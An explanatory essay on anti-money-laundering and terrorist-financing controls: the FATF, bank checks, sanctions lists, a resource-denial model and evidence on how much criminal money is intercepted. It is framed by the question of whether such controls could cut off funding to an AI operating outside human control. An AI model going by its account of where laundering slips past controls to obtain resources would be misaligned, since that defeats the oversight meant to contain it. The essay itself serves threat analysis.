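# Anti-money-laundering and terrorist-financing controls as resource denial, and whether they could limit a rogue AI

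## The rules and institutions that police illicit money

Money laundering is the handling of criminal proceeds to make them look lawful, or at least impossible to trace to the crime. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules make this a separate offence and require banks and many other firms to check their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious activity. Rules on countering the financing of terrorism (CFT) require the same firms to act against money intended to fund an attack. Nearly every country now has both sets of rules, in broadly similar form, because one intergovernmental body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), writes the standards and checks whether countries meet them.

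Governments use these rules to deny groups money as well as to convict launderers. A trafficking group, an armed movement or a banned weapons programme has to pay people and buy things, so a state that cuts off its money may weaken it without arresting anyone. Whether the same controls could limit an AI system that operated outside anyone's control and needed to pay for computing power depends a good deal on what the controls are and who carries them out.

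### One payment, from street cash to a house

Suppose a cocaine wholesaler has £400,000 in banknotes and wants to buy a house. Few sellers would accept the notes, and one who did would then have the same trouble using them. So the wholesaler has to get the money into a bank, move it around until its origin is hard to see, and then spend it on the house. The textbook names for these steps are placement, layering and integration.

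An associate of the wholesaler registers a company that runs a car wash, a business where customers often pay cash, and applies for a bank account. The bank must now do a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which means establishing who the customer is before opening the account and keeping that information up to date. A passport may be enough for a person, but for a company the bank must also find the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it, because the name on the registration papers may belong to a lawyer, a relative or another company. Many countries require the bank to look first for anyone who owns more than 25% of the shares, and then for anyone who controls the company by other means. If the associate tells the truth, the bank learns the wholesaler's name and can refuse the account. If he lies, the bank still has a record of what he said the business does and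 how much cash he said it expects to take.

In transaction monitoring, the bank compares that statement with what the customer then does. If a car wash declared takings of £5,000 a week and deposits £20,000, the bank's software should raise an alert, and an employee then looks for an innocent explanation. Some countries leave less to judgement. Banks in the United States, for example, report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury whether or not anyone suspects anything.

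If the employee finds no good explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report. The bank needs only a suspicion and doesn't have to know which crime produced the cash. Warning the customer is an offence called tipping off. The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, an agency that compares these reports with each other and with police or tax records, then passes the promising ones to investigators. Much of a report's value comes from matching it with other records, such as another bank's report on the same associate a year earlier.

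The criminologist Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, recounts that the American and Belgian financial intelligence units were administrative agencies, while others belonged to the police. The need to share information across that divide led to the Egmont Group, an association of these units that grew from 12 members in 1995 to 164 in 2020.

Suppose no one files a report, and the car-wash company sends the money to a second company abroad. Banks in different countries can seldom settle with each other directly, so they rely on correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account with another, often a large bank that deals in the relevant currency. A cross-border payment is made through debits and credits on these accounts. The correspondent bank in the middle handles payments for other banks' customers, whom it has never met.

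A correspondent bank can judge the payments it handles from the information attached to them and from what it knows about the foreign bank that sends them. Under the FATF's "travel rule", the sender's bank must pass on details of the sender and the recipient. National regulators implement the rule, and Mondaq's *FATF Revises AML Standards for Certain Funds Transfers* gives the American threshold as $3,000. American institutions must also consider the foreign bank's business, the purpose and expected activity of its account, and the quality of supervision in its home country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The correspondent may therefore notice an odd payment that the first bank missed, though it knows far less about the customer.

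Finally, the foreign company buys the house. Where a country follows the FATF standard in full, the estate agent and the lawyer or notary handling the sale have duties much like the bank's. They must identify the company and the person who owns or controls it, ask about the source of the money where the risk looks high, and report suspicions. This is the second point at which the wholesaler should be identified.

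If investigators connect the house to cocaine, a court can freeze it. Freezing blocks any sale or transfer while the case runs but doesn't change who owns the house. Confiscation takes ownership away permanently, usually after a conviction, though some countries also allow it in civil proceedings against the property itself. The interception rate, which is the share of criminal money that is frozen or seized, is much disputed.

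### The FATF and its assessments

The FATF cannot arrest anyone or pass laws. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, a year after a United Nations convention signed in Vienna committed states to criminalise the laundering of drug money. Levi notes that before the convention, almost no countries except the United States and Britain had made this a crime. Japan joined the FATF in 1990, Russia in 2003, China in 2007 and India in 2010, though Russia's membership is now suspended. The FATF became permanent only in 2019.

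Most countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that are modelled on the FATF and assess their own members. Together, the FATF and these bodies include more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

The standards are 40 Recommendations with interpretive notes. They cover the offences a country should have in law, the duties of private firms, the transparency of companies and trusts, the powers of investigators and cooperation across borders. The FATF (2012) text has been amended many times, most recently in June 2026, and the changes are a fair guide to where governments thought illicit money was getting past the controls. Amendments explicitly added cryptocurrency businesses in October 2018, tightened the rules on beneficial ownership for companies in 2022 and for trusts and similar arrangements in 2023, and revised the rules on recovering assets later in 2023. But since February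 2025 countries have had to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. This is part of what the FATF calls the risk-based approach, under which firms are supposed to focus on the customers and payments most likely to be criminal.

None of this binds a bank until a national parliament or regulator turns it into law. The FATF's leverage comes from mutual evaluations, in which officials from several countries assess another country. The assessed government first sends evidence on how its system performs. The assessors then visit, draft a report and hear the government's objections face to face. Independent reviewers also read the draft. FATF's *More about mutual evaluations* stresses that the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. The plenary then discusses the report.

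Assessors check a country's technical compliance, meaning whether it has the laws that the 40 Recommendations call for, and separately its effectiveness, meaning whether those laws achieve anything. A country might do well on the first and badly on the second if, for example, it has an excellent law on beneficial ownership but its company register is full of false names.

For effectiveness the assessors use 11 "immediate outcomes". The Art of Service's *FATF 40 Recommendations*, a vendor's compliance guide, names the subject of each, and they fall into rough groups:

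- the country's understanding of its risks and the coordination of its policy, and its cooperation with other countries (outcomes 1 and 2);
- the supervision of regulated firms, and the preventive measures those firms take (3 and 4);
- the transparency of companies and trusts (5);
- the use of financial intelligence, the investigation and prosecution of laundering, and confiscation (6 to 8);
- the investigation and prosecution of terrorist financing, and the preventive measures and financial sanctions against it (9 and 10);
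- financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction (11).

The wholesaler's money would have tested outcomes 3 to 8, roughly in order. Each outcome is rated high, substantial, moderate or low. The labels sound milder than their definitions. "Moderate" means that a country still needs major improvements, according to the guide that the Isle of Man GSC, the island's gambling regulator, gives to the firms it supervises. A rating is the assessors' judgement of how well a system performs against the country's particular risks, not an estimate of how much dirty money passes through.

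The current fifth round of evaluations began in 2024 and should take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). Each evaluated country now receives a list of key actions to complete within three years. The plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 and on Mexico and the United States in October. The same standard applies to states with very different means. In the world's least developed countries, assessors rated 84% of the outcomes they examined as low, according to remarks by FATF's president, Giles Thomson, reported in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

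### The grey and black lists

A poor evaluation can put a country on one of two public lists. The country first has a year under observation to fix the worst faults. The plenary then decides by consensus whether to list it, according to Uganda's financial intelligence unit (FIA, 2025).

The grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", holds countries that have serious gaps and have agreed to a dated action plan for closing them. The plans are specific. FATF (2026) recorded in its June statement that Angola, on the list since October 2024, still had to improve the supervision of firms outside banking, give its authorities timely access to beneficial-ownership information, show more laundering investigations and prosecutions, show that it could pursue terrorist financing, and implement financial sanctions without delay. A country leaves the list once the FATF judges the plan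 substantially complete and a visit confirms it. Bulgaria took three years to leave, from October 2023 to October 2026. Haiti agreed to a plan in June 2021 and has made progress, but all the deadlines have expired with work still to do.

In June 2026, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions. On 30 October, FATF removed four (Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco) and added none, leaving 18.

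The FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to grey-listed countries, and it warns them against dropping whole classes of customers. Banks often react to a listing anyway, and Levi reports that correspondent accounts can become harder and more expensive for listed countries to get.

The black list covers countries under a "call for action", currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), the Finnish financial supervisor's summary of the plenary decisions, lists different demands for each. For North Korea, the FATF wants governments to end correspondent relationships with its banks, close those banks' branches and subsidiaries abroad, and limit business with its people. For Iran, it urges countermeasures such as restrictions on new bank branches. It says Iranian law leaves exceptions in the offence of terrorist financing and lacks a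 proper system of financial sanctions. For Myanmar, it asks only for stricter checks, in proportion to risk, but has said it will consider countermeasures if the country makes no further progress by February 2027. It also singles out the fraud and scam operations based there.

Levi overstates what black-listing does by itself in describing it as a worldwide ban on dealing with the country, on pain of prosecution. The National Law Review points out that an American bank's obligations come from domestic law and sanctions, and that the FATF's lists are an input to its risk assessment. Britain ties its law more closely to the lists. Its regulations require stricter checks on business involving "high-risk third countries", and HM Treasury uses its *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) to tell firms when the FATF's lists have changed.

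### Terrorism, weapons and the sanctions lists

Some governments were concerned about terrorism before international AML rules took shape around the drug trade. In the late 1970s Italy required its banks to report large cash deposits because it worried that the Red Brigades were funding themselves through bank robberies. But the 1988 Vienna convention covered only drugs, because that was what every state could agree on. The Council of Europe's 1990 convention covered the proceeds of crime generally. Levi recalls that at a UN conference in 1994, China and Russia still wanted to limit AML to drug money. On a research visit just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he found almost no interest in money laundering at the World Bank.

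On 28 September 2001, the UN Security Council obliged every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. In October, the FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing. It added a ninth, on cash couriers, in 2004 and merged all nine into its 40 Recommendations in 2012.

Terrorist financing fitted awkwardly into laundering controls, which were designed to trace dirty money back to a crime. Money for an attack may come from an unsuspicious source, such as a salary, a shop or a charity collection, and the crime has yet to happen. Later amendments widened the definitions to cover what armed groups were doing. A 2015 amendment extended the standard to payments for foreign fighters' travel, and a 2016 amendment added oil and other natural resources to the definition of "funds or other assets".

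The Recommendations have covered the financing of weapons of mass destruction since 2012, and since 2020 they have required countries and firms to assess the risk that someone will evade the related sanctions. The payer may be a government spending lawful funds, so only the buyer's identity or the type of goods might reveal what the payment is for.

Since the money itself may look clean, both additions rely heavily on targeted sanctions. Unlike an embargo on a whole country, these apply to named people, companies or ships. The Security Council, the United States, the European Union and Britain each keep lists of them. A firm subject to a list must freeze any assets it holds for a listed person and must not provide that person with more, even if no court has convicted them. Unlike confiscation, a freeze leaves the person as the owner of the assets, but it can last for years.

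Banks put this into practice with screening software, which checks the names of customers and of the parties to each payment against the lists. Matching names does little good if a listed person hides behind a company, so sanctions depend on beneficial-ownership information as much as drug-money investigations do. American rules, for example, also block any company in which listed persons together own half or more, even if the company itself is not listed. Indiscriminate freezes can also stop food and medicine. In June 2026 the FATF amended its recommendation on terrorism sanctions to keep these sanctions from blocking money and goods needed for humanitarian aid.

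### Private firms as police

At nearly every step of the wholesaler's route, the job of noticing something fell to an employee of a private company. Governments chose a system in which the state defines the duty, firms carry it out at their own expense, and regulators fine those that fail. These "unpaid agents of the state", as Levi calls them, were at first bankers, and later also accountants, lawyers, notaries, estate agents and even car dealers.

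Banks are well placed to detect and stop illicit payments because they already see deposits, hold customers' documents, and can refuse a payment before the money has gone. To monitor everyone's accounts in the same way, a police force would need either an enormous staff or powers that few parliaments would grant.

A bank that is robbed or defrauded loses money and wants the police involved, but it may lose nothing when a trafficker deposits his takings, and may even profit from the account, as Levi observed as early as 1991. Penalties give banks a reason to act against laundering. Levi puts regulatory fines on financial institutions between 2008 and 2019 at $36 billion, and grave breaches can also put a firm out of business or an employee in prison.

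An American bank therefore maintains an AML programme with internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers. It also has a reason to turn away customers it is unsure about, since it may be fined for missing a trafficker but loses only some business by refusing a blameless customer. This leads to "de-risking", in which banks close the accounts of whole categories of customers, including charities, despite the FATF's objections.

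AML is based on the old, simple idea that without receivers of stolen goods there would be few thieves, and without ways to hide and spend the proceeds there should be less crime. Levi finds hardly any theory behind AML beyond this common sense, and very little debate about it while the system was growing. He also raises the possibility that if large fortunes became too hard to store, the same amount of crime might continue but be spread among more criminals.

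## What resource denial is and when it can work

Resource denial means weakening an actor by keeping it from getting the money, goods or services it needs. It works if the actor can no longer do something it still wants to do, or has to do less of it. The amount of money authorities seize is therefore a poor measure of success. Police might seize $50 million from a trafficking group without reducing its trafficking. A manufacturer might delay a weapons factory by a year by refusing to sell it a single machine.

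### Other aims of the same controls

AML rules and sanctions also serve deterrence, coercion, justice and intelligence. If laundering becomes so expensive or risky that the cocaine wholesaler who wanted to turn £400,000 in banknotes into a house gives up the trade, the controls have deterred him, because he could have continued but chose not to. The controls would have denied him resources if he had wanted to continue but couldn't pay for the next shipment. A court that confiscates the house may be serving only justice, since he shouldn't keep the proceeds of a crime even if he has already retired. The bank's report on his car wash may be most useful as intelligence, because it leads the police to the people he pays.

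Denying a suspect resources can conflict with gathering intelligence on him. Closing his bank account stops his payments through it, but investigators can then no longer use those payments to trace where his money goes.

Coercion is mostly something governments do to other governments. One state cuts off another's trade and offers to restore it if the other changes its policy. Coercion requires two things that denial does not: a demand that the target could meet and, as Iacoviello (2025) points out in *International Economic Sanctions*, a believable promise to lift the sanctions afterwards.

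Sanctions researchers often use a distinction that the political scientist Francesco Giumelli set out in a 2011 book. Sanctions may coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain what it can do, or signal that it has broken a norm. Resource denial, as used here, is close to constraining. Giumelli, Hoffmann and Książczaková (2021) note in *The when, what, where and why of European Union sanctions* that official EU documents describe only the first purpose, changing behaviour.

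Judging every sanction as an attempt at coercion makes the record look worse than it is. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* reports a research consortium's findings on the UN's targeted sanctions. Those meant to constrain or signal were ineffective in most cases, but they worked 27% of the time, compared with 10% for those meant to coerce. Part of the gap may reflect the standard for success, since it is easier to make a target's life somewhat harder than to make it reverse a policy.

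The two aims also call for different timing. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions coerces better than imposing them, because a target that gives in to the threat spares both sides the cost. But a target that expects sanctions can stockpile goods and line up other suppliers, so a government that wants to constrain it does better to act without warning. Kustra, in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, uses this to explain why 34% of the cases in a large sanctions dataset began without a threat. American sanctions on al Qaeda came with a few hours' notice. Kustra sees no punishment that could have changed its members' minds, because they had vowed to die for their cause.

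### Al Qaeda's money

The American campaign against al Qaeda's finances worked poorly as resource denial but well as a source of intelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officials said that cutting off the group's money would limit its ability to carry out more attacks. Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study for the commission that investigated the attacks, judged that cutting it off completely had been "essentially impossible", but that tracking it had proved a very effective way to find operatives and supporters and to disrupt plots.

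The sums help to explain both results. Before the attacks, al Qaeda raised about $30 million a year, mainly from donors in the Gulf and by diverting money from charities. The plot cost at most $500,000. If the leaders put the plot ahead of everything else, governments would have had to stop about 98% of a year's income to make it unaffordable. The hijackers' transfers looked routine, and no bank had a reason to refuse them, but they left a paper trail linking the hijackers to each other and to the people who had sent the money. Banks can supply a customer's records quickly once investigators have his name, even if they can't pick out a terrorist among millions of customers.

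Denial had some success. Al Qaeda's budget had fallen significantly by 2004, but its expenses had fallen too, because it no longer paid about $20 million a year to the Taliban, who had lost power. Governments froze little money after the first few months. Roth and colleagues still saw symbolic and deterrent value in the freezes, which is close to what Giumelli calls signalling. Their favourable verdict on intelligence rests partly on classified files, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

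### A simple model of usable funds

A little algebra shows why taking money from a group so often leaves its activity unchanged. The model is this text's own illustration, and its figures are hypothetical. An actor's usable funds over a year are

U = S + Y(1 − p)(1 − c)

where S is its savings, Y its income, p the interception rate and c the cost of laundering, as a share of the money that goes through the launderers. The authorities take their share first, and laundering then eats up a share of the rest. R is what the actor needs to spend in the year to do what it does. Denial binds only when U is below R.

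Suppose a group has no savings and an income of $100 million. If the authorities intercept 1% and laundering costs 10% of the rest, the group keeps 100 × 0.99 × 0.90 = $89.1 million. If the authorities instead intercept 5%, the group still keeps 100 × 0.95 × 0.90 = $85.5 million. The fivefold increase in seizures reduces the group's usable funds by only about 4%.

Whether the missing $3.6 million matters depends on R. If the group needs $60 million, its surplus shrinks from $29.1 million to $25.5 million. Its leaders are worse off by about an eighth, which might deter someone from joining them, but they can still pay for everything they paid for before. If the group needs $87 million, the same loss leaves it short and it has to drop something. So a modest control can have a large effect on an actor that is already near the line and none on one that is far above it. (In *The Economics of AI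 Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar result for controls that raise the cost of acquiring a dangerous AI capability.)

Setting U equal to R gives the interception rate at which denial starts to bind:

p* = 1 − (R − S) / (Y(1 − c))

For the group that needs $60 million, p* is 1 − 60/90, or about 33%. If it also has $20 million in savings, p* rises to about 56%. It can spend those savings only once, though, so a control that fails in its first year may start to work in its second. If an actor's savings alone exceed its need, even intercepting all its new income would leave it with enough money.

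Laundering costs matter about as much as seizures. With p still at 1%, raising the laundering cost c from 10% to 14% leaves the group with $85.1 million, slightly less than it had after the fivefold increase in seizures. We therefore can't conclude from seizure figures alone that AML controls are useless, because the controls might seize very little and still make laundering much more expensive.

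The model's weakest part is its assumption that R is fixed, since an actor can usually choose what to give up. In Kustra's own, more general model, a government divides its income between the resources for a policy that others object to, such as fissile material for a bomb, and everything else it wants. If sanctions raise the price of fissile material, the government buys less of it and scales back the policy. Kustra finds that only sanctions of this kind have an unambiguous effect. Sanctions on other goods can backfire, because a dictator who can no longer import fine wine might spend the money on his weapons programme. Leaders who lose income may also cut their own luxuries first and leave the programme alone.

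Money may also not be what holds an actor back. A binding constraint is the resource whose shortage limits what an actor does, so that more of any other resource would not help. A group with $10 million and nobody who can build a bomb is limited by skill, and it would still be limited by skill if a bank froze half its money. If the bank froze nearly all of it, money could become the binding constraint instead.

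### Four conditions for denial

Resource denial works only if the actor needs a large amount of the resource, cannot easily replace it, and has to get it from suppliers who can refuse and actually do refuse.

The model implies that denial can work only if the actor needs a lot of the resource, because savings or a small income will cover a small R. For goods, "a lot" is relative to what the actor already holds or can buy unnoticed. A dozen specialised machines may be a large order when only a few firms in the world make them.

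The usual way to get around resource denial is to find a replacement. *How Targeted Measures Are Changing the Global Economy* (Giumelli, 2024) sorts what sanctions withhold into things a target cannot replace, things it can replace by spending extra money or time, things it can replace easily, and things it never needed. Denial can stop an actor only in the first case. In the second, imposing that extra burden may still be worthwhile.

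Resource denial tends to become less effective over time. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of the sanctions that changed a target's behaviour did so in their first year, while over 60% of the failures lasted more than three years. They attribute this to the target's economy adjusting. But the figures would show a similar pattern even without any adjustment, because governments lift sanctions that have succeeded and keep those that haven't.

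Resource denial can work only if the actor gets resources from suppliers who can refuse it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that coercive sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between the sanctioning country and its target exceeds 10% of the target's economic output, compared with a third of the time overall. Those figures are for coercion, but denial also depends on existing trade, because a state can't withhold what it never supplied. An armed group that taxes market traders at gunpoint gets its money from people who can't safely refuse.

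For denial to work, suppliers that are able to refuse an actor must also know whom they are dealing with and be willing to lose the sale. Giumelli notes that with sanctions, this burden falls on shipping companies and insurers as well as banks. Enough suppliers must also refuse. If nine sellers turn the actor away but the tenth can fill the whole order, the actor can still get everything it wants by paying the tenth seller's price. This is why Biersteker and van Bergeijk expect more from sanctions that many countries join.

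### Applying the conditions

A plot by three men to bomb a railway station doesn't meet the condition of quantity, because it needs too little money. The London bombings of 2005 cost about $15,000, according to the Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008), and three people with ordinary jobs could save that much. Since their savings would exceed what they need, no interception rate would stop them in the model. Their banks could refuse the payments but would have no grounds to, since spending one's wages isn't suspicious. The plotters are more likely to be limited by skill, secrecy or access to a particular chemical. If they had no substitute for the chemical, a shopkeeper who refused to sell it might do more to stop them than the banks could.

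A drug cartel needs a lot of money to pay growers, drivers, gunmen and corrupt officials, but it normally earns far more than they cost. Its customers pay in cash and many of the people it employs will take cash, so much of its working money never has to pass through a bank that could refuse it. If anything, the model overstates the damage here, because money the cartel spends as banknotes avoids the cost of laundering. The cartel's leaders mostly need banks, lawyers and estate agents to turn their profits into assets such as houses. Refusing them these services can make the trade less rewarding, but the cartel can still pay for its next shipment. AML controls on a rich cartel are therefore more likely to produce deterrence, confiscations and evidence than denial.

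Denial is more likely to work against a group that pays thousands of fighters. If such a group paid 10,000 men $300 a month, it would have to raise $36 million every year. Some may fight unpaid out of belief or fear, but probably not all of them for long. Biersteker and van Bergeijk likewise think that sanctions on most armed groups should aim to constrain them, because a group fighting for its survival or its faith will rarely give way.

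How well denial works then depends largely on where the payroll comes from. Banks can refuse donations from abroad, but they cannot stop a group from collecting taxes in cash in territory it controls. After its leader moved to Afghanistan in 1996, al Qaeda used banks less and relied more on couriers and informal money movers. Some of the most useful refusals may come from donors. After al Qaeda carried out attacks inside Saudi Arabia in 2003, the Saudi authorities became stricter and Gulf donors thought less of the group. Roth and colleagues report that its Saudi income fell. If a foreign government funds the group, sanctions can also reduce what that government has to give. Kustra cites the American sanctions on Cuba, which reduced its support for rebel movements abroad but did not end it.

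A nuclear programme comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but for goods more than for money. A government can usually find the money by taxing its people or cutting other spending. But it may be unable to make the specialised equipment at home, and the few foreign firms that make it can refuse to sell.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the strongest case for denial. Lopez and Cortright (2004) concede that UN sanctions failed in their original aim of forcing Iraq out of Kuwait, although they later helped make it accept weapons monitoring. The sanctions worked much better as denial. From 1996 the UN controlled the account that received the proceeds of Iraq's authorised oil sales, and American estimates put Iraqi military spending in the 1990s at under $1.4 billion a year, down from more than $15 billion in 1989. Smuggling and kickbacks still earned the government about $10 billion between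 1997 and 2002, but Lopez and Cortright say that most of this went on the army, the security services, palaces and bribes, leaving almost nothing for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Other governments also kept the goods themselves out of Iraq. They stopped shipments of specialised aluminium tubes and blocked attempts to buy a magnet production line and a filament-winding machine. One consignment of missile gyroscopes got through, but weapons inspectors recovered it from the bottom of the Tigris.

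It's hard to say how much of this the sanctions achieved alone. Bombing had wrecked Iraq's industry in 1991, inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme by 1997, and a multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships over ten years. Lopez and Cortright credit the combination of sanctions and inspections. Few other targets of resource denial have faced military and inspection measures comparable to these.

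Ordinary Iraqis suffered badly under the embargo, which covered nearly all trade for its first six years. Commonweal's *Sanctioning Death in Iraq* blames the sanctions for keeping the country in ruins after the bombing, with an economy that shrank from $66 billion a year to $11 billion. In May 2002 the Security Council approved a narrower system focused on weapons and the goods needed to make them.

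## How much criminal money the controls stop

Published estimates put the share of criminal money that authorities seize at about 0.1% to 1.1%. Even the higher figure is far too low to leave an ordinary criminal group short of funds. But seizure figures don't measure any effect the controls have on crime itself or on launderers' fees, and the evidence on those effects is thinner and harder to interpret.

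### The interception rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that the controls have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of the $3 trillion that criminals make. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, gives a wider range of 0.1% to 1.1%. It draws on Pol, the European police agency Europol, a coalition against financial crime, and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011).

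These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Some governments count money they have frozen but not yet confiscated. The total can also mean either all criminal income or only the part that criminals launder. Some criminal income doesn't need laundering, such as money a burglar spends on groceries. Fracassi and colleagues cite the coalition's figures of $3.6 trillion for all criminal income and $2.7 trillion for the laundered part.

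Both totals are poorly supported. The usual starting point is an estimate that the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave in a 1998 speech to the FATF, which put money laundering at 2% to 5% of the world's economic output. Ferwerda (2026) says in *The money laundering market* that this range had no empirical support. Most later estimates fall within it, including some that economists built with proper models, but nobody has been able to test their accuracy. The FATF tried to produce a documented estimate between 1996 and 2000 but failed.

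Writers also convert the range, 2% to 5% of world output, into dollars carelessly. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* gives $800 billion to $2 trillion for 2025, which implies a world economy of $40 trillion. ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* puts world output at $105 trillion in 2023, which would make the range $2.1 trillion to $5.25 trillion.

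The share of criminal income that authorities take is small even if the estimate of total income is off by a factor of two. If criminals make half as much as Pol assumes, his $3 billion becomes 0.2% of their income, and if they make twice as much, it becomes 0.05%. The same changes would turn the highest published estimate, 1.1%, into 2.2% or 0.55%. In the model of usable funds, a group that earned $100 million and needed $60 million ran short only when authorities took about a third of its income. For $3 billion to be a third of all criminal income, the world's criminals would have to make only $9 billion a year between them, which is far below anyone's estimate.

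The average hides a lot of variation. Police may seize most of one group's cash and cripple it, while hundreds of other groups lose nothing. The rate also doesn't strictly measure AML controls, since officers who find cash during a drugs raid may have had no help from a bank. Pol is cautious about the figures, calling the interception rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness in *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018) and the data "poorly validated" in a 2020 abstract.

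### What the controls cost

Pol compares the $3 billion with the more than $300 billion a year that banks and other businesses spend on compliance, which is more than a hundred times as much. He also counts $8 billion in penalties. Among other estimates of compliance spending, Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) gives $206 billion for financial institutions in 2023, while ECAEF gives $274 billion for 2022. Fracassi and colleagues use a range of $200 billion to $400 billion, taken from a consultancy's study on the website of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has a commercial interest in how firms see these costs.

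Even at a ratio of a hundred to one, the controls could still be worth having. They wouldn't pay for themselves out of confiscated money, but most police forces don't either. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, attempted a fuller accounting for the European Union. He listed fewer crimes, less laundering and a safer financial sector as benefits, along with fines and confiscations. The costs included lost privacy and the burden on the wider economy.

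He could not find enough data to fill in the list for any real country, so he combined the data he had from the 27 member states into an imaginary country of 10 million people. Its financial intelligence unit cost about €2.9 million a year. Supervising the regulated firms cost about €14.3 million, though the figures behind that average ranged from €0.3 million to €112 million. No government could tell him how much its police and prosecutors spent on AML.

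Governments probably spent much less on the controls than private firms did, as one would expect of a system that relies on firms to do the policing. The Basel Institute's figure of $206 billion, spread evenly over the world's population, comes to roughly $250 million for every 10 million people, and presumably much more in rich countries. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the American system complicated, expensive and apparently "far from effective", though they acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

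### Whether crime falls

Rich countries tend to have stricter AML rules than poor ones, and they also differ in many other ways that affect crime, so comparing strict countries with lax ones would not show whether the rules reduce crime. Fracassi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the timing of FATF assessments. The FATF and its regional bodies assess each country about once in ten years and fix the order at the start of each round. In the 2014–2024 round, a country's place depended mainly on its place in the previous round, so the timing of its assessment was not a response to sudden changes in its crime or trade.

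Countries also tighten their controls mostly while they are under assessment. Their average score for technical compliance, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an assessment report, but by only 0.07 in the seven or so years before the next one. The researchers matched each assessed country with five others that had similar incomes, populations and earlier scores but were not due for assessment around then. They compared how the assessed country and its matches changed from two years before the report to four years after it.

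Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% in the assessed countries, relative to matched countries. Banks may have spotted more laundering, or prosecutors may have tried harder because the FATF was watching. Cross-border trade fell by an average of 3.7%, but less where a country's rules moved closer to those of its trading partners. Foreign direct investment, in which companies buy or build businesses abroad, rose by 8.1%. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that checks burden trade heavily because it involves many separate payments, whereas an investor goes through the checks once and then benefits from a cleaner financial system.

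The effects on trade and investment are less certain than the averages suggest. In the year before the report, trade in the assessed countries rose by about 3% relative to the matched countries, and investment fell by about 7%. These changes are nearly as large as the average effects, and they happened before the assessment could have caused them. The later changes are larger, with trade down about 10% by the fourth year and investment up about 15%, so the assessment may well have had some effect.

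The researchers found no clear change in crime itself across 14 other measures. These covered corruption, bribery and fraud, the street prices of heroin and cocaine, overdoses and drug treatment, and several counts of human trafficking. Recorded fraud rose by about 11%, but the statistical evidence was weak, and we would expect one or two results of that strength by chance among 14 measures.

The study found no measurable effect, but the controls could still have had one. If controls make the cocaine trade more expensive, the drug's street price should rise. The study estimates a rise of 2%, with a margin of error (calculated from the published statistics) that runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 8%. So the controls could have added 5% to the price without the study detecting it. Its price data also cover only Western Europe.

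Crime records can also hide an effect because AML controls may reduce crime while revealing more of it. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds a year and the police record 40 of them. If tighter controls cut frauds to 80 but help the police record half of them, the official figure is still 40. This can't explain why drug prices and overdose deaths didn't change, since neither depends on what the police record. But four years may be too short for new laws to change the drug trade, and some of the crime may have moved to countries with weaker controls.

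The study also measures the effect of a fairly small change in compliance. The assessed countries and their matches all had AML rules already, and an assessment improved compliance by less than half a grade. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that slightly better compliance quickly brings a large fall in crime, but they don't show what would happen if a country abolished its controls.

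### The price of laundering

Launderers' fees are a more direct test. Levi writes that criminals pay for money they can use in lawful markets without much anxiety about confiscation. If controls make that harder to provide, launderers should charge more. Ferwerda (2026) argues that controls may raise the price even if they don't reduce the amount laundered. Criminals with large incomes eventually have to launder the money if they want to spend it, so many will pay a higher fee rather than launder less.

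*Name Your Price*, by Nazzari and Favarin, compiles the fees that launderers charged in 88 large American criminal cases between 2007 and 2024. The median fee was 8% of the sum to be laundered. It was 7% for the proceeds of drug trafficking and of fraud, but 26% for those of cybercrime. The sample is small and consists of operations that investigators uncovered, so it may not represent launderers who never get caught. An earlier version of the paper, with 90 cases, gave an overall median of 9%.

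Criminals lose far more to an 8% laundering fee than to seizures. Suppose a group earns $100 million and launders all of it. At Pol's rate of 0.1%, the authorities seize $100,000, while the launderers keep about $8 million. Even if the authorities seized 1.1%, the launderers would still get about seven times as much as the state. So if launderers can charge 8% because of AML controls, most of the money that criminals lose to the controls goes to launderers' fees.

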